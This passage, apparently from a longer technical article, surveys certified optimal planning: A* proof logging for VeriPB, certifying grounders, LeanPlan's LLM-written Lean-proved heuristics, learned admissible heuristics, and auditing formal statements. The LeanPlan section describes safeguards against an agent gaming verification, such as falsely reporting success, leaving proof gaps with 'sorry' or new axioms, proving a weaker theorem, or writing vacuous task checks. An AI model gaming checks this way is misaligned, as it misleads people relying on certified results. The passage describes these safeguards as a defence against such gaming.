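Each action moves the task at most one line down this list and adds 1 to the cost, so the invariant still holds. VeriPB would still have to check every move between floors, but a person wouldn't. Blind search cannot find these five lines, and some planning tasks almost certainly have no short certificate.

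### What A\* writes down

A\* can log most of the proof as it searches, so the planner doesn't have to search again to produce a certificate. The value of *B* isn't available until A\* finds a plan, so A\* writes placeholder variables for conditions such as "the cost is at least 7". It defines these variables at the end, replacing any number below 0 with 0 and any number above *B* with *B*.

Whenever A\* closes a state *s* by taking it from its queue with path cost *g*, the planner logs a reification for "the state is *s* and the cost is at least *g*". For each action applicable in *s*, it also logs a derivation that the next state and its cost satisfy the final invariant. If the next state is closed, its own reification covers it. If A\* had already reached that state at a lower cost, one more line shows that the higher cost also meets the lower threshold. Actions whose preconditions fail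 in *s* need no separate derivation, because propagation finds the failed precondition.

When the search ends, some states are still open, meaning that A\* has generated them but not expanded them. A\* did not need to expand such a state *s* because *g* + *h*(*s*) was at least *B*. To justify this, the heuristic must come with its own invariant. The invariant must hold for *s* at any cost of at least *B* − *h*(*s*), every action must preserve it, and no goal state may satisfy it at a cost below *B*. It is in effect a small lower-bound certificate that starts from *s* with part of the cost already accumulated. The final φ holds for a pair if the pair meets the condition for some closed state or the heuristic's invariant for some open one.

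A pattern database, for example, ignores some of the state variables and stores the exact remaining cost for every state of the smaller task. If the one for the lift task keeps only the passenger's status, it stores 2 for waiting, 1 for aboard and 0 for arrived. With *B* = 4, the heuristic's invariant requires a cost of at least 2 if the passenger is waiting, 3 if aboard and 4 if arrived. Boarding and leaving each lower the stored value by 1 and raise the cost by 1. Moving the lift only raises the cost. The search therefore needs its own entries for only five of the eight states in the table, namely the four with the passenger waiting and the one with the passenger aboard at floor 2.

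This invariant is the same for every state that the heuristic evaluates, so the planner proves its inductivity and goal lemmas only once. Each further state takes one RUP step. Dold and colleagues point out that the earlier rule system had no clear way to avoid exploring the smaller task again for every evaluation.

With *h*-max, each evaluated state has its own invariant. In one state, which the search reaches at cost 1, the passenger is waiting and the lift is at floor 3. *h*-max estimates that 3 more is necessary, so A\* can leave the state open. From that state, *h*-max estimates a cost of 1 to get the lift to any other floor, 2 to get the passenger aboard and 3 to get the passenger to the destination. The invariant adds the cost of 1 for reaching the state, so the total must be at least 1 in any case, at least 2 if the lift is at a floor other than 3, at least 3 if the passenger is aboard,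 and at least 4 if the passenger has arrived. Boarding preserves the invariant because the lift has to be at floor 2, where the cost is already at least 2.

A\* and the heuristic must work correctly to produce the proof, but the verifier can check it without relying on either. If A\* closed a state at the wrong cost, a derivation that the certificate needs could fail, and the verifier would then reject the certificate.

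### How much extra work the planner does

Dold and colleagues show that logging slows A\* down by at most a constant factor, provided that producing the heuristic's proofs adds a similarly limited overhead. The factor could be 2 or 10, but it doesn't grow with the task, because each logged item corresponds to something the search has to do anyway. Generating a state takes time proportional to the number of variables, and so does writing its reification. Each derivation about an action corresponds to generating one successor.

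Pattern databases meet the condition. The inductivity proof goes through all actions once for each state of the smaller task, as does a simple program for building the database. Faster programs skip the states that can't reach the goal, and Dold and colleagues give a variant of the certificate for these programs that also omits them.

The case for *h*-max is less complete. Defining the invariant adds only a constant factor, because *h*-max already computes the numbers in it. But the inductivity proof has to cover every action for each evaluated state, and for many actions this takes time proportional to the number of variables. The extra work is still polynomial, though the paper's count doesn't show that it adds only a constant factor.

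It is still a conjecture that other heuristics can produce such proofs efficiently. Dold and colleagues expect the format to handle cost partitioning, which splits each action's cost among several heuristics so that their estimates can be added without overestimating the true cost. They call it perhaps the most important technique in optimal planning, so a certifying planner without it would be at a disadvantage. Each new task also needs its own certificate, whereas Pereira and colleagues have a language model prove once that a heuristic is admissible for a whole domain.

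### Proof sizes so far

The 2025 paper contains no experiments, and nobody seems to have published an implementation or measured proof sizes since. None of the papers accepted by ICAPS (2026), the main planning conference, has a title on the subject. The only measurements of optimality certificates on planning tasks are still those for the earlier rule system. We also can't tell much about a proof's absolute size from a constant factor. If a search closes a million states with 20 possible actions in each, the log will contain 20 million derivations just for the actions.

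The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) also used VeriPB. Solvers had an hour for each problem and could write up to 100 GB of proof, which VeriPB and CakePB then had five hours to check. The solvers wrote more than 5 TB in total, of which 700 GB belonged to finished proofs that a problem had no solution or that a solution was optimal. The organisers' file server couldn't keep up, so they had to write a file system that compressed proofs in memory.

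Writing proofs barely reduced the number of problems the best solvers could solve. In the main optimisation track, which had 585 problems, one version of RoundingSat solved 321 without writing proofs and 318 while writing them, and the checkers confirmed 317 of those 318 answers. Another solver, Exact, gave 297 answers, of which the checkers confirmed 262. The winner of the track solved 369 problems but did not write proofs, so users still have to choose between getting the most answers and getting certified ones.

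Checking proofs can be harder than writing them. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that, for one kind of MaxSAT solver, writing proofs adds only limited extra work, but checking them remains a challenge. If the same is true of planning proofs, the checker will be the bottleneck.

Lean users may also be able to use these proofs, since *PBLean* (2026) brings pseudo-Boolean certificates into Lean. According to *RPX* (2026), *PBLean* does this by reflection, which avoids the memory needed to build a huge explicit proof.

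### A formal proof of the method

The soundness of each certificate depends on the short argument about invariants and on a much longer list of definitions. Traytel checked both in Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean, in *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026). The formal proof covers the soundness theorem, the logging of A\*, and the certificates for pattern databases and *h*-max. Language models wrote most of the proof. Traytel steered Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on the part up to the soundness theorem, and Claude Fable 5 did the rest with little interaction.

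Many of the theorems assume, for instance, that A\* has stopped with its open and closed states in a certain condition. If a theorem's assumptions contradicted one another, Isabelle would accept any conclusion from them. Traytel ruled this out by applying each set of assumptions to a small concrete planning task. For that task, the formal proof shows that a particular plan is optimal.

Traytel's version of RUP simplifies the real rule by accepting every constraint that follows logically, whether or not propagation would find it. This doesn't affect soundness, because the real rule accepts fewer constraints. But the formal proof that a finished A\* run yields a valid certificate shows only that the necessary constraints follow, not that VeriPB could verify them in the short steps that Dold and colleagues describe. Their claims about proof length and overhead still depend on the written proofs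 in the paper.

### From the task description to the ground task

The certificates apply to STRIPS tasks, so checking them can't reveal an error in the translation from PDDL. Part of that translation is grounding, which means replacing each general action with one copy for every suitable combination of objects. For example, "move from one floor to another" becomes 12 actions in a four-floor building and 39,800 in a 200-floor building. If grounding leaves out one of these actions, the planner may miss a better plan.

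*Towards a Certifying Grounder* (Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues, 2026) describes a grounder that logs a proof of its own work. It takes known facts and general rules written in a restricted form of first-order logic, not PDDL, and produces an equivalent set of rules without "for all" or "there exists". In one example, a rule applies to every object with property P and requires that either the object has property R or some object has property Q. There are three objects. Objects 2 and 3 have P, and object 2 has Q. The grounder writes one copy of the rule for object 2 and one for object 3, then replaces "some object has Q" with the three possible cases. Because object 2 is known to have Q, both copies are already true, and the grounder deletes them. The log names the rewriting rule used at each step and the exact place where it applies. A separate checker repeats the steps and compares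 the result with the grounder's output symbol by symbol.

The grounder finished 505 of the 515 test problems. Writing the log took hardly any extra time, and checking usually took two to three times as long as grounding. The checker ran out of memory on 66 of the 505 problems and ran out of time on three more. Proofs ranged from a few hundred lines to millions.

These results make a certifying grounder for PDDL look feasible, but it would also have to justify discarding actions that can never happen, as PDDL planners do. That takes an argument about which states are reachable as well as a series of logical rewrites.

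### Keeping only the invariant

A lower-bound certificate contains an invariant and the proofs of three lemmas about it. In *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking*, presented at a workshop in June 2026, Helmert and Schindler consider what happens if the planner leaves out the proofs, producing what they call a stripped certificate. The checker then has to find the proofs itself, which is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

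Engineers who verify hardware already work this way. To certify that a circuit can never reach an unsafe state, their programs supply a second circuit that contains an invariant. Helmert and Schindler translate planning tasks into this setting. The circuit's memory holds the state variables and the cost digits, its inputs select the next action, and a state is "unsafe" if it reaches the goal for less than *B*. A hardware certificate has to pass five tests. After the translation, it passes two automatically, and the other three are the initial state, inductivity and goal lemmas.

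The 2024 Hardware Model Checking Competition was the first to require such certificates. The checker finished within reasonable time on every certificate, usually in a fraction of the time the competing programs had taken. It also found 21 invalid certificates. The entrants didn't find the requirement especially burdensome, and there were more entrants than in earlier years. Helmert and Schindler leave open whether general-purpose solvers are good enough for stripped certificates to work as well in planning. They also ask whether the extra memory that hardware certificates may add would help certify partial-order reduction, a planning technique that avoids trying the same independent actions in every order.

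Stripping removes the propagation steps, which are the part least worth reading for a person. A reader can go through the table for the lift task, or the five-line invariant, without them. But stripping doesn't shorten the invariant, so after a blind search in the 200-floor building, the reader would still have 400 entries to read.

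## Language models that write a heuristic and prove it

A planner that certifies each plan separately has to write a thousand optimality certificates for a thousand lift tasks. LeanPlan, a system by Pereira and colleagues, instead reuses the same proof for every task in a domain. A language model writes a heuristic for the domain and a Lean proof that the heuristic is admissible. The planner then runs A\* with this heuristic on new tasks, without calling the model again. Together with a second Lean proof, which is the same for all domains, the admissibility proof guarantees that the plans are optimal.

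### What the model has to prove

An ordinary program translates the PDDL domain into a Lean file, which fixes the definitions that the heuristic and its proof can use. A coding agent then gets this file, a set of training tasks and a library of lemmas. In the experiments, the agent ran on the language model GPT-5.6 Sol and could edit files, compile them and run the planner. It had to write the heuristic, the proof and a list of yes-or-no tests that a task must pass before the planner relies on the proof. Pereira and colleagues call this list a "certificate", but "task checks" is a clearer name because the list proves nothing about a particular plan.

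For every task that passes the checks, the proof has to establish two properties:

- *h*(*s*) = 0 for every reachable goal state *s*.
- *h*(*s*) ≤ cost(*a*) + *h*(*s*′) whenever an action *a* leads from a reachable state *s* to a state *s*′.

The second property is consistency. A consistent heuristic that is zero at every goal state is admissible. The proof can ignore unreachable states, since a plan that starts in a reachable state passes only through reachable states. This helps because a sensible heuristic may well give wrong values for impossible states, such as one in which the lift is at two floors at once.

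Each property concerns a single state or a single action, so the agent can look for violations before it attempts a proof. LeanPlan has a command that checks reachable states of a training task and reports any action that breaks the consistency rule. If it finds one, no proof exists and the agent has to change the heuristic. Otherwise, the agent tries to prove the two properties and uses Lean's error messages to fix failed attempts.

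A heuristic that always returns zero has both properties, so correctness alone is easy to prove. Finding a heuristic that is also informative is hard. The agent's instructions are to beat Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, on the training tasks and then to keep improving. The agent tried about ten variants per domain.

### The lift heuristic

For Miconic, the agent arrived at this formula:

*h* = 2|*W*| + |*R*| + |*F*|.

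*W* is the set of waiting passengers, and *R* is the set of passengers aboard. *F* is the set of floors the lift still has to visit. It contains the destinations of all these passengers and the floors where passengers are waiting, except the lift's current floor. Each waiting passenger needs two actions, one to board and one to leave, while each passenger aboard needs only the second. The lift has to make at least one move for each floor in *F*.

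In the lift task, the value starts at 4 and falls by 1 with each action of the plan:

| Action | Waiting | Aboard | Floors still to visit | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 2 and 3 | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 |
| Move to floor 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 |
| Board | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Move to floor 3 | 0 | 1 | none | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

The plan has 4 actions, so the starting value proves it optimal if no action in any lift task can lower the value by more than 1. A move leaves both passenger counts unchanged and brings the lift to one floor, so it removes at most one floor from *F*. When a passenger boards, 2|*W*| falls by 2 and |*R*| rises by 1. *F* stays the same because it already excludes the current floor, where the passenger was waiting, and still includes the destination. When a passenger leaves, |*R*| falls by 1, and *F* again stays the same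 because the destination is the current floor.

This argument works for any number of floors and passengers. The formula also gives the right minimum cost when the lift task changes. The cost is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 if the passenger waits at floor 1, and 4 + 0 + 2 = 6 if a second passenger makes the same trip. Adding a fifth floor that nobody needs doesn't change the formula's result.

Pereira and colleagues print a small piece of the argument in Lean. It states that if one of *w* + 1 waiting passengers boards while *r* are riding, the passenger part of the formula falls by exactly 1, or

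2(*w* + 1) + *r* = 1 + 2*w* + (*r* + 1).

Lean's arithmetic procedure proves this in one line, but they point out that the line covers only the arithmetic. The full proof also has to show that the boarding action in the PDDL file changes the counts in this way, that *F* doesn't shrink, and that the compiled program computes the same number as the formula. A human reader would take most of that for granted.

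The formula isn't always exact. Suppose the lift is at floor 1, one passenger wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3, and another wants to go from floor 3 to floor 2. The formula gives 4 + 0 + 2 = 6, but the lift has to visit one of the two floors twice, so the cheapest plan costs 7. LeanPlan would still return an optimal plan, because A\* would search through the possibilities that the formula leaves open. But a person who has read the heuristic knows only that every plan costs at least 6. The search rules out 6, and LeanPlan doesn't keep a proof of that. The formula probably gives too low a number often in large buildings. LeanPlan solved 37 of the 90 Miconic test tasks with this heuristic and 30 with none, and the gain should have been larger with an exact formula, because there would have been little left to search.

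### Task checks

The argument about the lift depends on each passenger having only one destination, which PDDL doesn't enforce. If the task file gave the passenger two destinations, floors 3 and 4, the passenger could leave at either, so the plan of cost 4 would still work. But *F* would contain floors 2, 3 and 4 at the start, and the formula would overestimate the cost as 5. The task checks for Miconic prevent this by requiring exactly one destination for every passenger in the goal. They also require that the goal consists only of passengers arriving, that the lift starts at no more than one floor, and that no passenger waits at more than one. LeanPlan runs the checks before each search and doesn't use the heuristic if any check fails.

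The agent chooses these checks itself, so it could write checks that no task passes, which would make any theorem about the passing tasks trivially true. LeanPlan therefore accepts a heuristic only if all training tasks pass. An agent could still write checks that accept little besides the training tasks. The planner would then reject most new tasks, but this would not cause wrong answers. In the experiments, only three of 1,170 test tasks failed their checks. All three came from Cisterns, a new domain about moving water between tanks, and Scorpion solved one of them. Pereira and colleagues suggest that more varied training tasks could have led the agent to a heuristic that covered such cases.

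The checks also exposed an error in a public benchmark. In Floortile, robots paint floor tiles and must not move onto an occupied tile. One training task from the 2023 competition listed a tile as clear although a robot stood on it, so a second robot could have moved there. A planner would have solved the task as written, without detecting the error. The competition's organisers have since corrected the file.

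### How LeanPlan accepts a proof

An automated controller decides whether to accept the agent's work and ignores the agent's own reports of success. Lean permits several ways to leave a gap in a proof. The commands `sorry` and `admit` skip a step, `native_decide` accepts the result of running compiled code, and a new axiom can assert anything. The controller rejects files that contain any of these. It then rebuilds the proofs and the planner, confirms that the theorems use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and runs the task checks on every training task.

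Finally, it tests how well the heuristic performs. With the new heuristic, A\* must solve at least as many training tasks as Scorpion and expand fewer states in total on the tasks that both planners solve.

An agent might also try to cheat by proving a weaker theorem, so a shared file fixes the form of the theorem it must prove. The theorem must be about the compiled function that A\* calls, not a separate version of the heuristic that could differ from it.

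### Which parts a person can follow

The prompt doesn't require the heuristic to be short or readable, so any readability is a by-product. Some of the other heuristics are as clear as the one for the lift. In Orrery, a new domain about a clockwork model of the solar system, each action turns two coupled wheels by one mark each, so half the total distance of all wheels from their goal marks, rounded up, is a lower bound on the number of actions needed.

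The heuristic for Satellite is much harder to check. Satellites have to turn towards targets, switch on instruments, calibrate them and take images. The heuristic counts the missing images and the satellites that must end up pointing somewhere, and adds five more terms. One of these is 0 if the instruments that are ready can take all the missing images, 1 if one more instrument would be enough, and 2 otherwise. Another counts the directions in which images are missing, except those where a satellite has to end up pointing anyway, since one turn could serve both purposes. Although each term makes sense on its own, the sum is a valid bound only if no action lowers it by more than 1, so a reader has to go through every kind of action and check its effects on all seven terms and their exceptions.

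Cisterns is difficult in another way. Each action moves one unit of water through a hose to a tank whose level is at least two units lower, and the goal fixes the levels of some tanks. Suppose four tanks in a row hold 8, 5, 3 and 0 units, and the goal is 6, 5, 3 and 2. The first tank has to lose two units and the last has to gain two. No hose joins the first tank to the last, so no single action can both drain the first and fill the last, and every plan needs at least four actions.

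A better bound comes from giving each tank a number, which Pereira and colleagues call a potential. Number the tanks 0, 1, 2 and 3. Multiply each tank's number by its surplus over the goal level and add up the results:

0 × 2 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0 + 3 × (−2) = −6.

Moving a unit to a neighbouring tank changes this sum by exactly 1, and the sum is 0 at the goal, so every plan needs at least six actions. Six is the true minimum, since two units each have to pass through three hoses.

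In a real task the tanks form a network and good choices aren't obvious. LeanPlan picks 28 sets of gains and losses by simple greedy rules and computes 17 candidate sets of potentials, one of them with a maximum-flow algorithm. The heuristic is the largest of the resulting bounds. The task checks confirm that no action in the task changes any of the bounds by more than the action's cost. The Lean proof doesn't show that the calculations behind the bounds are right. This is the certifying-algorithm idea again, with the sets and potentials as witnesses. A reader can understand why a valid potential gives a lower bound without knowing how the program found it, but won't learn much about a particular network from 17 lists of numbers.

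The formula is usually the best place to start reading. For Miconic, the main function is three lines of Lean, plus some helper definitions. The task checks are mostly plain statements about a task, such as "no passenger waits at two floors", though a few are technical. For example, one check in Floortile compares the size of the task's tables with a very large constant.

Pereira and colleagues don't report how long the Lean proofs are, or that any person has read one. They report that the agent produced about 103,000 tokens of output per domain, which is about as much text as a novel. That total includes everything the agent later discarded, so a finished proof is probably shorter. For comparison, Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger (2026), in *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans*, needed 10,377 lines of Lean to formalise A\*, three simpler search algorithms and several standard heuristics.

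### Results

Pereira and colleagues tested LeanPlan on ten domains from the competition's learning track and on three that they had not yet published, so the model can't have seen those in public training data. Each domain had 90 test tasks, and the planners had five minutes of processor time for each. The agent produced an accepted heuristic and proof for all 13 domains, at an average of about 70 minutes and US$17.30 per domain. This table compares LeanPlan with Scorpion's recommended configuration in some of them:

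| Domain | What the heuristic mainly counts | LeanPlan solved | Scorpion solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | Nuts to tighten, missing spanners, distance to the gate | 72 | 30 |
| Qubit Routing | Operations left, swaps to bring qubits together | 22 | 7 |
| Orrery | Half the wheels' total distance | 20 | 18 |
| Miconic | Boardings, departures, floors to visit | 37 | 40 |
| Satellite | Missing images and six other terms | 25 | 27 |
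| Cisterns | Largest of many bounds on water transfers | 25 | 26 |
| All 13 domains | | 348 | 272 |

More than half of LeanPlan's lead comes from the Spanner domain, where each spanner works only once and the heuristic detects when too few are left. Scorpion solved more tasks than LeanPlan in five of the 13 domains. But LeanPlan did especially well on tasks larger than any in training, which are also the tasks where a proof is most valuable. It solved 53 of the 595 such tasks from the competition, while Scorpion solved 13.

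The verified search loses surprisingly little performance. Without an informative heuristic, LeanPlan solved 162 tasks and Scorpion 166, and LeanPlan's search took about 1.5 times as long. The evidence for the method as a whole is weaker than the number of test tasks suggests, because Pereira and colleagues used one language model and ran it once per domain. They plan to release the code when the paper is accepted, and outsiders can't recheck the proofs until then.

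### What still has to be right

According to Pereira and colleagues, a user has to trust Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime system, LeanPlan's PDDL parser, and the Lean definitions of what PDDL means. The compiler and runtime matter more here than in mathematics because the kernel checks a theorem about a function, but machine code compiled from that function finds the plan.

Grounding is also worth checking, because the optimality theorem is about the grounded task on which A\* runs and would still hold if grounding left out an action. LeanPlan has lemmas for creating the actions and for removing those that can't help to reach the goal. It also removes actions whose preconditions can never be true together, but the paper doesn't mention a lemma for that step.

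The guarantee also has some stated limits. Every action must cost 1, and the theorem covers only plans that cost less than 2⁴⁰, the number LeanPlan uses in place of infinity. This cost limit is no restriction in practice, but it means that LeanPlan can't certify that a task has no plan. When the heuristic marks a state as a dead end, the proof shows only that no plan from there costs less than 2⁴⁰.

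### One proof per domain or one per task

When a proof covers the whole domain, the planner's only extra work on each task is the task checks, whereas writing certificates slows it down. A person who wants to understand the guarantee also has to read only one argument, which covers buildings of every size.

LeanPlan doesn't produce anything a user could give someone else to check. The user has to trust that the compiled program ran correctly, or run it again. Certificates also work in domains where nobody has developed a heuristic, and they can handle actions with different costs.

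It should be possible to combine the two. The pseudo-Boolean certificates in the previous section need an invariant, and a consistent heuristic supplies one directly:

cost so far + *h*(*s*) ≥ *B*.

In the lift task, *B* is 4. The inequality holds at the start, where the cost is 0 and *h* is 4. Each action adds its cost to the left side and lowers *h* by at most that cost, so the inequality stays true. At a goal *h* is 0, so the cost is at least 4. This one line could replace the table of eight states that blind search produced. For the two passengers who want to swap floors, *B* is 7 but the formula gives only 6 at the start, so the certificate would also need entries from the search. Nobody seems to have built such a planner yet.

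### Learned heuristics with a statistical guarantee

Most learned heuristics are neural networks, and it is hard to prove anything about all their outputs, so some researchers settle for making overestimates rare. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, trained networks to reproduce Rubik's Cube pattern databases, which store exact distances for a simplified version of the puzzle. Their training method penalises overestimates more than underestimates. The networks overestimated between 3 in 10 million and 9 in 100,000 of the stored values. With ordinary training, the rate was between 2 in 1,000 and 15 in 100.

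None of these rates is zero. Futuhi and Sturtevant describe the network for the cube's eight corner pieces as fully admissible, but the rate they report would mean about 26 overestimates among its 88 million entries. Two other networks have a few thousand. An ordinary way of compressing the same database, which groups entries and keeps the lowest value in each group, never overestimates. But the compressed corner database had an average value of 6.84, compared with 8.76 for the network, so the compressed database would guide a search less well.

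They also prove that a plan can exceed the optimal cost by no more than the largest overestimate on an optimal path, so the excess is small if all the errors are small. But nobody knows the optimal path in advance, and their bound from training data limits only the average excess over many tasks. A user therefore can't tell whether a particular plan costs much more than the optimal one.

Sahay (2026), in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, tests a trained network on scrambled puzzles and then subtracts the largest overestimate it finds from all later estimates. This removed every overestimate the tests could detect, but Sahay acknowledges that it does not guarantee the same for all states. Neither method can replace a proof of optimality for someone who needs one.

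### Heuristics that are admissible by construction

Another approach limits machine learning to choices that can't make a heuristic inadmissible. In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026) had a language model write Python programs that choose which state variables to keep in each pattern database. A poor choice weakens the heuristic but never makes it overestimate, so the program needs no proof of its own.

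The planner still has to combine the databases without overestimating the cost. Suppose two passengers are both going from floor 2 to floor 3, and each has a database that also tracks the lift. Each database gives 4, but their sum, 8, is more than the true cost of 6 because it counts the two moves twice. Cost partitioning avoids this. If each database counts only half the cost of a move, it gives 1 + 1 + ½ + ½ = 3, and the sum is 6.

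Barral, Cappart and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning*, train a neural network to choose how to split each action's cost among the databases. The network's last layer turns any numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so the databases together never count more than the action's full cost. The combined heuristic therefore stays admissible even if the network chooses a poor split.

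These guarantees are simpler than LeanPlan's, but they limit what a heuristic can be. The programs of Phung and colleagues solved 61 of 210 test tasks, while the best standard way of choosing patterns solved 75. The whole gap came from Miconic, where their program solved 4 tasks and the standard method solved 20. These totals aren't comparable with LeanPlan's because the test tasks were different. Phung and colleagues call their programs interpretable, and a person can read the one for Miconic and see that it follows each passenger's journey. But that explains only which facts the heuristic uses. The numbers come from large tables, where a reader won't find a reason why a plan costs at least 37, such as "two actions for each waiting passenger".

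A guarantee "by construction" also holds only if the planner's code for building and combining the tables is correct. Behnke and colleagues have proved in Lean that pattern databases are admissible and that cost partitioning preserves admissibility. But their proofs apply to their own planner, which failed to solve a lift task with only 18 state variables.

### Who wrote the earlier proofs

Machine-checked proofs about lift heuristics are older than LeanPlan. In the 2022 paper *Mechanically Proving Guarantees of Generalized Heuristics*, Abdulaziz, Pommerening and Corrêa used the proof assistant Isabelle to study a Miconic heuristic that another program had learned from examples. The heuristic gives each passenger a score from 5, if they are waiting and the lift is elsewhere, down to 1, if they have arrived. In the lift task its value falls 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 along the plan. The heuristic can't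 prove a plan optimal because its starting value is an overestimate and its value at the goal isn't zero.

They proved that in every state where the goal has not been reached but still can be, some action lowers the heuristic's value by at least 1, which is nearly the opposite of consistency. A search that always takes such an action never gets stuck and finds a plan quickly, but the plan may not be optimal.

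LeanPlan took from this work the idea of stating a domain's assumptions openly, but it divides the labour between person and machine very differently. In the earlier work, Abdulaziz and colleagues supplied ten facts that stay true throughout any lift task, such as that a passenger who has arrived is not aboard, but had not yet proved them. For each kind of situation, a person had to pick the action that makes progress and guide Isabelle through part of the argument. One general theorem about such heuristics took around 500 lines.

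Four years later, Behnke and colleagues used Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean, for some of their proofs. It contributed 2,025 of their 10,377 lines and proved several heuristics admissible without help. For *h*-max, it failed after seven attempts and succeeded only once the researchers had split the argument into two parts and stated what each had to show.

LeanPlan's agents had no human help during its 13 proofs, so nobody needs to know even the outline of the arguments. In the two earlier projects, a person had to know at least the outline of the hard arguments before the machine could finish them.

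## The case for auditing the statement and its assumptions

The kernel accepted LeanPlan's 13 proofs without anyone having to follow them. On one view that is fine, because people are better off reading the formal statement, the definitions behind it and its assumptions. These are usually far shorter than the proof, and no checker can verify that they describe the right lift.

### Three layers of verification

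Kallel and El Louadi give this view its fullest recent defence. They divide verification into three layers:

| Layer | What it asks | Who or what can answer | Cost as results multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivational validity | Does every step follow? | A kernel | Falls towards zero for each check |
| Representational fidelity | Does the formal statement mean what people intended? | An expert who knows both the subject and the formal language | Stays about the same for each result |
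| Epistemic significance | Is the result new, and does it matter? | The research community | Rises |

Supporters of auditing argue that when machines make proofs easy to check, the work shifts to checking the statement and its assumptions. A mathematician who reads a proof line by line also notices whether the theorem makes sense, because following the argument requires understanding what it is about. Once a kernel checks the proof instead, someone has to check the theorem's meaning separately. If an audit takes *a* hours and qualified people have *H* hours a year for audits, they can audit *H*/*a* results a year, however many results the machines produce.

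### Why a checker can't settle the meaning

Kallel and El Louadi also hold that no future tool will take over the fidelity layer. In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer argued about computer programs that a formal proof establishes relations between formal objects, so no proof can establish that a formal description fits a running machine, which isn't a formal object. Kallel and El Louadi extend his argument to mathematical questions as mathematicians understand them, which they say aren't formal objects either.

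Suppose a building manager wants a program to check that the PDDL file describes the lift correctly. The program needs a second formal description to compare the file with, perhaps the manufacturer's specification. It can prove that the two agree, but someone has to decide whether the specification fits the lift. Checking the specification against a third description would raise the same question about the third. Kallel and El Louadi call this the grounding regress, and it ends when a person judges that some formal text means what it should.

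Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which a faithful translation into Lean requires, is in general harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop). So no algorithm can translate every text faithfully. This result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent people from working out what one file about one lift means.

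They also show that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not follow the written proof. How much this matters depends on what the reader needs. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes statement fidelity, where the formal version establishes the same claim, from argument fidelity, where it also follows the author's argument. Someone relying on an optimality certificate needs only statement fidelity, and there is usually no written argument for the certificate to follow.

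### What partial checks can do

Fetzer's argument rules out a proof that a formal statement is the right one. It doesn't rule out evidence, and several kinds are cheap.

A successful proof is some evidence against mistakes in the statement, because many such mistakes make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. The statement compiles, but no proof of it will. The same post discusses the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formalised. The statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and the author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that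 Axiom's system proved the theorem.

This evidence is one-sided, because a mistake can also make a statement weaker and easier to prove. "Every plan costs at least 3" is true of the lift task and has a proof, but it does not show that a plan of cost 4 is optimal. If a faulty definition of a plan ruled out every sequence, "every plan costs at least 1,000" would also be true.

Auditors can also remove a premise and see whether the proof still passes. *TrustBound* (2026), which concerns payments started by AI agents, removed eight premises from its Lean proofs one at a time, and Lean rejected all eight versions. The proofs therefore use those premises, though the premises could still be false.

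Planning is well suited to testing on small cases. Anyone can work out how the minimum cost in the lift task changes if, for example, the passenger waits at floor 1 instead. If the formal definitions give a different answer, they contain a mistake. A person still has to supply the expected answers, so the regress ends in human judgement, as Kallel and El Louadi say. But that person makes several easy judgements instead of one hard one, and a single failed test is enough to expose a mistake.

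*SWE-Proof* (2026), which has language models fix software and prove the fixes correct, describes much the same limit. Its mechanical checks can show that a specification is consistent, that small changes break it, and that it holds on every input tried, but not that it is about the right thing. The project has other language models check that by looking for faults.

Fetzer's argument shows that the last step is a judgement, but not that a human must make it. The objection to leaving it to models is practical. When Meta had AI systems formalise 26 mathematics textbooks, other AI systems did most of the checking for meaning, according to Eigner and colleagues. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the result as riddled with errors. It also reports that experts were satisfied with later formalisations of Fermat's Last Theorem and of the classification, so models can get the meaning right.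 But a model checking another model's work may well misread a sentence in the same way and miss the error.

### A small text that few people can check

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results by an internal model. Each came with a Lean proof, and the statements were in separate files. Kallel and El Louadi measured the proofs at 20.6 MB and the statements at 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1, so a person who reads only the statements reads about a quarter of one percent of the Lean code. The statement files range from about 1 KB to 11 KB.

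The files are short but hard to read, because they contain 218 new definitions for 38 theorem statements. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that mathlib, Lean's shared library, has over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors. Many people have used and corrected those definitions. The new ones have had no such scrutiny, so the reader has to compare each with its standard meaning. One statement about codes on spheres needs 60 new definitions for four theorems. Another, on the difficulty of a lattice problem, defines its own Turing machines. The project's records give the review status as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that no human expert checked the meaning before release.

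Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, which would make the statement files easier to audit, even if longer. But the library has gaps. Xena Project mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines on top of mathlib.

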